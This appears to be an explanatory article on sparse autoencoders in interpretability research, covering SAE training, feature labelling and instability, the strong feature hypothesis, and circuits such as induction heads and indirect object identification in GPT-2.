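# Are sparse autoencoder features circuits or reasoning mechanisms?

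## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, neural network. It produces a dictionary, which is a long list of directions, called features, in the other network's activation space, and a rule for computing how strongly each feature is present at a given moment. People can label many features, for example as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". This has made SAEs one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts and processes that people can understand.

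Some papers present such features as showing how a model reasons. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features each on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They took the twenty most active features and looked for the tokens that activated them most strongly while the model worked through mathematics problems. Feature 4416 alone accounted for 82 of the top 100 tokens on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. The paper presents its results as a step towards interpreting "reasoning mechanisms".

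Finding a feature that fires on reasoning text does not by itself show how the model reasons. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such text also has its own vocabulary and style, so a feature may be responding to a recurring "wait" or "but". Identifying features also doesn't explain how they work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) divides its team's research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, into two steps, first identifying features and then describing the circuits through which they interact to produce an output. An SAE serves the first step. How much it can contribute to the second depends on which part of the model it is applied to and what its training rewards.

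### From tokens to logits

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block has several heads that run in parallel. Each head takes information from the vectors at some token positions and adds it to the vectors at others, and which positions it draws on depends on the vectors themselves. Information only travels forward through the text, so the model has the same vector at "bar" in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal" (an example from *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026).

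The MLP block processes each position separately. It maps the position's vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back. Each coordinate of the hidden layer is a neuron.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

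r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention block, m(i) the output of the MLP block, and r(0) the embedding. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The attention heads and MLP blocks do the computing, and the stream carries their results from one to the next. Cheng and colleagues trained their SAEs on the stream at layer 13. A vector from that layer is the sum of everything the earlier blocks have added, and nobody can work out from the sum alone which block contributed what.

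### More concepts than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find a model's concepts by looking at individual neurons, as researchers did for a while. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap somewhat.

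Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to store five artificial inputs in two dimensions and then recover all five. When the inputs were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each input was zero most of the time, the network stored additional ones at oblique angles. This arrangement causes interference, because one active input looks like slight activity in its neighbours. But inputs that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise. A purely linear network never showed superposition. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues call it very unclear how far the results apply to real ones.

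If large models do the same, one cannot read their concepts off individual neurons. Reading individual coordinates of the residual stream doesn't work either, because one could rotate all its axes and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore have to search for the directions that represent concepts.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE carries out that search. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, save the activation vector x at a chosen place in the model for every token, and train the SAE on these vectors. This training does not change the language model.

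The encoder turns x into a much longer vector of feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc measures how far x, less a fixed offset b, points in one particular direction. The bias b_enc shifts the result up or down, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

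where dᵢ, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

averaged over the saved vectors. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second punishes activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. The directions dᵢ must have a fixed length, or the penalty must take their length into account; otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe what the choice of λ trades off: a high value gives fewer active features and loses information, a low value gives a better copy that is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues used a Top-K SAE, which drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest activations (20, by the end of their schedule).

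Every SAE variant leaves some reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, which can be large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

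### Three features in two dimensions

For example, a residual stream with two dimensions could represent three concepts, A, B and C, along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, the SAE has learned exactly these directions, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has zero biases. The numbers below are rounded.

| What the model put into the stream | x | Before ReLU | f | x̂ | Error |
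|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A at strength 2, B at strength 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0.87) |

In the first case, ReLU removes the interference and the copy is perfect. In the second, A and B partly cancel. The SAE gives A an activation of 1.5 and B an activation of 0, even though its dictionary contains the right direction for B. Part of B's contribution ends up in the error.

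Now suppose that A and B often occur together at these strengths. A better encoder could output (2, 1, 0), which rebuilds x exactly with a penalty of 3λ. A fourth feature with the direction (0.87, 0.5), which points along x, would also rebuild x exactly, but with a single activation of 1.73 and a penalty of 1.73λ. The loss on these inputs is therefore lower with the fourth feature, whether or not any part of the model processes "A with B" as one thing.

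### What the training leaves out

The loss contains x, its copy and a charge for activity. It contains nothing about how x came about. If an attention head had copied A from an earlier token, or if an MLP block had computed it on the spot, the SAE would receive the same vector and return the same features. Nor does the loss contain anything about what happens next. Suppose that every later layer ignored the second coordinate of the stream in the example. B and C would then differ in nothing that matters to the model's output, and the SAE would still earn its reward for telling them apart. (A transcoder, a related network, learns to imitate what an MLP block does to its input.)

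Bricken and colleagues note that their training makes "no use of the downstream effects" of a feature, so those effects can serve as an independent check afterwards. They also worried that a powerful enough algorithm might extract information from the activations that the model itself can't access. They preferred an SAE partly for that reason, since its encoder resembles an MLP layer and should be about as powerful as one. This similarity makes it plausible that the model could use the information the SAE extracts, but it isn't evidence that the model does.

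A low loss is therefore a proxy for the actual goal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which reports a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4, acknowledges that better reconstruction and sparsity are not the ultimate objective. Templeton and colleagues write that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features capture the model's computations.

### Where the labels come from

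Training produces numbered features without names. Jørgensen and Hansen see an SAE as a set of unlabeled linear probes, which are simple detectors that each respond to one property of an activation. To label a feature, researchers run text through the model, record where the feature fires, and read the passages on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues display examples from the top 20. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activating passages for each of several features from 0 to 3 for how well the passage fitted the proposed label. Passages with strong activations fitted well, but those with weak activations fitted more loosely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires faintly on other San Francisco landmarks.

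These grades show that the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. The choice of text also matters. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset used to examine it.

Researchers can refine a feature's label by testing it on inputs that might contradict it. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python function. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fired on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It fired on division by zero as well, so they interpreted it as a feature for errors in code. These tests showed only when the feature was active. To learn whether it affected what the model did, they had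 to change its value and observe the output.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation means setting a component, such as a head, a neuron or an SAE feature, to zero or to its average over a dataset to see what changes. Using zero is simpler, but Arora and colleagues warn that it can put the model into a state unlike any it normally enters. Cheng and colleagues weakened their chosen features in steps, removing 10, 30, 50 and finally 100 per cent of the activation.

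Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping a feature, which means holding it at a chosen value. When they clamped the code-error feature at three times its highest recorded activation, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it at minus five times that maximum, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. Both values lie outside the feature's normal range, so the experiment shows how the direction can affect the output, but not how much it contributes on an ordinary prompt.

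Clamping sounds like an operation on the whole dictionary, but it comes down to a single direction. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen set out, one encodes x, changes feature i from fᵢ to a new value c, decodes, and adds the original error back. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels:

new x = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Ablating the feature to zero means setting c = 0. In the second row of the table, this turns (1.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87). Removing all of A would have left (−0.5, 0.87), so the ablation removes only the amount of A that the encoder detected.

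Patching means copying an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. It works best when the two prompts differ in only one respect, as in the grammar test that Arora and colleagues use. After "The parents", the model should continue with "are", and after "The parent", with "is". Researchers run the singular prompt and save the output of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the plural prompt with the saved output in place of that component's own. If the logit of "is" rises relative to that of "are", the component's output carries information about grammatical number that later layers use. Because the model itself produced the inserted activation on a real sentence, patching avoids the extreme settings that steering often needs.

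## How a neuron, a direction and a feature differ

Ablating a neuron, steering along a direction and clamping an SAE feature all change a vector of activations. But a neuron is part of the model, while a direction in the residual stream is one of infinitely many that a researcher could pick. An SAE feature is part of a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the finished model.

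### Neurons and the privileged basis

An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the axes of the hidden layer from other directions in the same space. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

Rotating a layer of neurons changes what the network computes. Suppose a hidden layer of two neurons receives (1, −1) and applies ReLU. The output is (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that one can reorder the neurons without changing the computation. In a ReLU network, one can also scale up a neuron's input and scale down its output by the same factor. The network therefore determines its neurons except for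 their order and scale.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, such as HTTP requests and Korean text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which concerns what a whole layer represents. A single neuron can become polysemantic by accident, even in a network with random weights. Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, but they may still be good units for tracing a computation. Arora and colleagues report circuits that are about as sparse in neurons as in SAE features.

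### Directions and SAE features

The residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own and therefore no privileged basis. A direction in it is any vector of length one, and the direction's strength in an activation is the dot product of the two. Whether a direction matters to the model depends on the weights around it. Its strength affects a later neuron if that neuron's input weights point partly along it, but has no effect on the model's output if all downstream input weights are at right angles to it.

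An SAE applies ReLU to each feature separately, so its features form a privileged basis for the SAE but not for the model. Removing a neuron generally changes the model's behavior, but deleting the whole SAE does not, because the model runs without it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls an SAE feature a "latent" and defines it as a learned feature "of the SAE rather than a feature of the data".

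### Three senses of "feature"

"Feature" can mean a property of the input, a direction in activation space, or a variable the model uses, and many definitions mix these. Leask and colleagues, for instance, describe features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, calls a direction an "atom" and uses "feature" only for a property of the input or something else abstract that the network might manipulate.

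A hypothetical case in the post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* shows why the distinction matters. Researchers train an SAE on a language model that is playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and one direction turns out to match the instances of strategic deception. But the model has no variable for deception. Its deceptive moves come from a more general variable, "power dynamics", together with others, and in these two games the resulting activations happen to cluster. The sentence "there is a strategic-deception feature" is then true or false depending on what it means:

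| Sense of "feature" | What the sentence claims | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | Some of the game records contain strategic deception | True |
| Direction in activation space | One direction is strong on those records and weak on the others | True |
| Variable the model uses | Later layers read the amount of deception when they choose a move | False |

Anyone who used the direction to detect deception would miss it outside these games, because "power dynamics" could produce deception there without the same cluster.

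A model can also use variables that people would not think to look for. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. A model might use a variable like this that corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and the text that activates it would offer few clues to its meaning. A small network trained on modular addition works with sines and cosines of its inputs, which nobody would have listed as properties of a sum.

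In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) count a part of a model as representing a concept if it activates when the concept occurs in the input and if manipulating that part changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. They observe that the usual labels for SAE features are based only on the first condition.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic define features as building blocks that the model uses in its computations, and they also use the word for the units of their sparse networks. In a footnote they explain that they prefer "feature" to "latent" because it implies a computational role, which makes it more appropriate for transcoder neurons than for SAE decoder vectors. A transcoder unit reads from the residual stream before an MLP block and writes part of the block's output, so it stands in for a step of computation, whereas a decoder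 vector only helps to rebuild an activation that already exists. But a transcoder, like an SAE, is a separate network from the model, and its units may not match the steps that the MLP block takes.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. If they were natural units, the model's own structure would determine them, and any well-trained SAE should find roughly the same ones. Leask and colleagues recall an example of feature splitting from *Towards Monosemanticity*. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters, and a larger SAE had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

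Transcoder features split too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have less general features. The researchers worked around the problem by grouping related features by hand.

In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general feature should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The sparsity penalty can produce such exceptions even when the model represents every city in the same way. Suppose the model adds a direction c to the stream for every U.S. city, and also adds a perpendicular direction n when the city is New York. Both directions have length one, so the activation for New York is c + n. With one SAE feature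 for c and another for n, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature with the direction (c + n)/√2 reconstructs the same activation at a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ.

For this saving, the city feature has to stay off when the text mentions New York. An encoder row of c − n keeps it off, because the row's dot product with c + n is 0. Its dot product with c, which the model also writes for Chicago, is 1. If the dictionary also has room for a Los Angeles feature, the city feature stays off for Los Angeles in the same way. The model still writes c for New York, though, and a later layer can read it. A researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude from the inactive city feature that the model had not represented a city.

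### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical units", which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Then they added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, which they call stitching. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice.

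Researchers compared the features of two SAEs, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. As a shortcut, they measured the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a feature in the larger SAE as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features were new. One of them fired on "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Small SAEs therefore miss some features that larger ones learn.

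A different problem with larger dictionaries is that one feature can combine several simpler ones. In an example from Leask and colleagues, three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a dictionary with room for nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty is lower with these combined features, for the same reason as with "A with B" in the earlier example. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

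The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. It is also an SAE under sparsity pressure, so there is no more reason to think the parts it found are indivisible than to think the original features are.

### The same data with different seeds

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features from the same data. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They then paired features across the two SAEs to maximise average similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features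 on an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of an SAE's features that appeared in no other SAE. With nine seeds, that share was still about 35 per cent. Some of these features had clear labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, so a clear label doesn't mean that another run would find the feature. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more features across runs than Top-K SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent overlap.

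Later work makes the disagreement look less alarming. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 per cent. Most features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the model, site, dictionary size and matching criterion all differ. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

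The unstable features changed individually across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. The SAEs seem to differ mainly in which directions they use to describe that region. For unstable features, then, we may learn something about the model from the region, while the individual directions depend on the seed.

More training data makes features more reproducible, but it may not be enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE they had trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of SAE, 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already fairly close at 5 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs will end up with the same features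 given enough data, provided that two conditions hold. Training must approach the lowest possible loss, and every dictionary that reaches this minimum must contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to a failure of the first condition, because training can get stuck in the loss's many local optima. The shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found cast doubt on the second, since several sets of directions may describe such a region about equally well.

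### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights, which had learned nothing. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 sampled features per SAE, then used only that label to judge whether marked tokens activate the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise, the scores fell to near chance.

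A network with random weights can't predict text, yet its activations contain directions that people can label. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is sparse, in that any given concept appears rarely, and that random layers preserve or even amplify this sparsity. If so, such a network has features in two senses, as properties of the input and as directions in its activations, but it hasn't learned to use them.

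Features in the later layers of the trained models did, however, respond to a wider range of tokens than those of the random networks, which stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues accordingly claim only that average label scores can't show that SAEs have found what a trained model has learned, not that SAEs miss it. They also cite earlier work on chess records, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

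Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in which every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing one fact while preserving others, such as moving Paris to Japan but keeping its language French, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. These close scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because a similarity of 0.8 still lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. With completely frozen decoder directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and the explained variance of one type of SAE dropped from 0.85 to 0.58.

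In their other experiment, Korznikov and colleagues knew the true directions in advance. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When all the directions were equally common, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the other three almost none. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but Top-K recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. So an SAE can find the true directions under favourable conditions, but you can't tell from its reconstruction score whether it has. They present their results as a critique of how the field evaluates SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

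### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the idea that networks represent features as directions. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong version all or nearly all of them are. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong version and this assumption both hold, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model's entire computation. On this basis, some researchers have proposed making models safe by listing every feature and checking whether it is dangerous.

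Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. One objection is that it's unclear which concepts count as simple. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and a larger dictionary doesn't settle the question, because a large enough one could give every data point its own direction. Another objection is that a feature's meaning may depend on where the model uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but many of them looked much more specific when judged by the text that activated them most strongly.

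The most far-reaching objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly anywhere. A chess player who pictures the board still has to choose a move on it, so at some point a process must simply produce moves. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, without any single part of the program holding the reason. AlphaZero runs its search as explicit code, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search inside a language model's weights. The example shows only that a system can behave as if it had a variable that no direction contains. A reader commented on the essay that current techniques can't yet distinguish between the strong version being false and its being true with features that people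 can't interpret.

Most critics of SAEs agree that none of this makes them useless. Smith argues that SAEs need only the weak version together with superposition. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call a set of SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. The task matters a great deal, though. One good example may be enough to show that a model represents something worrying, even if another SAE would have divided the space differently. Showing that a model represents nothing worrying would require a complete list, which no SAE has been shown to provide.

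*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* accepts that SAE features may simply be good tools for describing and steering activations, but argues that claiming the model itself uses them requires further evidence. It proposes testing whether someone can tell five real SAE features from five invented ones with similar properties, using only the model's weights and at most one prompt. This is possible in toy models of superposition because the weights visibly line up with the features. For language models, the post cites only partial evidence.

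## What a circuit is, with three that were worked out

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph of a neural network", consisting of features and the weighted edges between them. Each feature is a neuron or a direction within a layer, and each edge is the weight between two features in adjacent layers. These weights determine what the features do together.

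Olah and colleagues took their examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons responds to curves in a particular orientation. It receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights from the detector with the same orientation form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros, so the neuron fires when that detector detects short pieces of curve all along a longer one. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron. To check this interpretation, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They also found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

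Language model researchers use the word "circuit" more broadly. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) allow a node to be a whole attention head and count any interaction between two nodes as an edge. Arora and colleagues build circuits from MLP neurons or SAE features. They treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and their edges represent causal influence, which can vary between inputs.

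Under any of these definitions, a set of nodes without edges is not a circuit, because the same nodes can compute different things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top of an image region with wheels at the bottom. Suppose, as a simplification, that such a neuron computes ReLU(w₁ × wheels + w₂ × windows − 1), where each input is 0 or 1:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Wheels only | Windows only | Both | What the neuron detects |
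|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wheels and windows |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | Wheels or windows |
| (2, −2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Wheels without windows |

All three rows have the same nodes. Recording when each neuron fires would help tell the rows apart, but it wouldn't show where the car neuron's input comes from. For example, a neuron that fires only on pictures with both wheels and windows might be responding to headlights instead.

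### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. They also do the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. Let m be a measure of performance, such as the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. Arora and colleagues define two scores, averaged over a dataset:

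Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, C̄ is the model with the circuit itself ablated, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

Suppose the logit difference is 4.5 in the whole model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 4.1 with only the circuit intact, and 2.1 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then (4.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9, and completeness is (2.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.4. The circuit alone can produce most of the effect, but the rest of the model can still produce a good part of it without the circuit.

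Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either works. A researcher who finds only one will measure a faithfulness of 1. But ablating that circuit changes nothing, so its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score.

Both scores concern which parts of the model matter for a behaviour. To find out what those parts do, researchers have to run other experiments or read the weights.

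### Induction heads

If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", a language model tends to predict "sat". In many models, a pair of attention heads in different layers produces this behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* first described the pair in small models with attention blocks but no MLPs.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and each earlier one. The larger the dot product of the query with a position's key, the more the head "attends" to that position, which means that it adds more of that position's value to the residual stream at the current one. The pair works as follows:

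1. At the first "sat", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and writes into the stream that this token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" matches the query.
3. The induction head attends to "sat" and copies it, which raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

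The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

In small attention-only models, the weights show the connection between the two heads. The matrix that produces the induction head's keys reads from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head writes to. An SAE might well find a feature for "the previous token was 'cat'" in that stream. The feature would correctly describe what the stream contains, but it wouldn't show that a later head's attention depends on this information.

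Olsson and colleagues also tested the connection by changing the architecture. A one-layer model can't form induction heads in the usual way, because no earlier head can supply the keys. It also shows little in-context learning, which they measure by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They then let each key in the one-layer model include part of the key from the preceding position, which provides the information that a previous-token head would otherwise deliver. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning.

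When Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no such ablations for their largest models, where the main evidence was that induction heads appeared during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. They acknowledge that another mechanism that formed at the same time could have caused the improvement. A later experiment supports a causal role for induction heads in somewhat larger models, at least for one task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads,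 chosen at random, had little or no effect.

Models can produce the behaviour that defines an induction head in more than one way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different arrangement. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, rather than a token's identity. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one to find the token that followed the copy. A test with repeated random tokens would give the same result for both arrangements.

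Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how these heads form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

### Indirect object identification

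Wang and colleagues studied a more complicated behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. On sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, by 3.56 on average. The task has become a standard test for other methods, including SAEs, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

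The proposed circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. In the names below, S stands for the subject, "John".

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | That the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | The position of the first "John" |
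| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Which name and which position to avoid |
| Name-mover heads | Final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", by raising its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | Final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" with the opposite sign, which lowers its logit |
| Backup name-mover heads | Final "to" | Varies | "Mary", but mainly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the connections by working backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt and replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names. Path patching passes this replacement directly only to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of the name movers, whereas ordinary patching passes it to every later component. If the logit difference falls, the receiver depends on that head.

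In this way, they found four heads that affected the answer through the name movers' queries. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these S-inhibition heads because the heads normally suppress attention to the subject.

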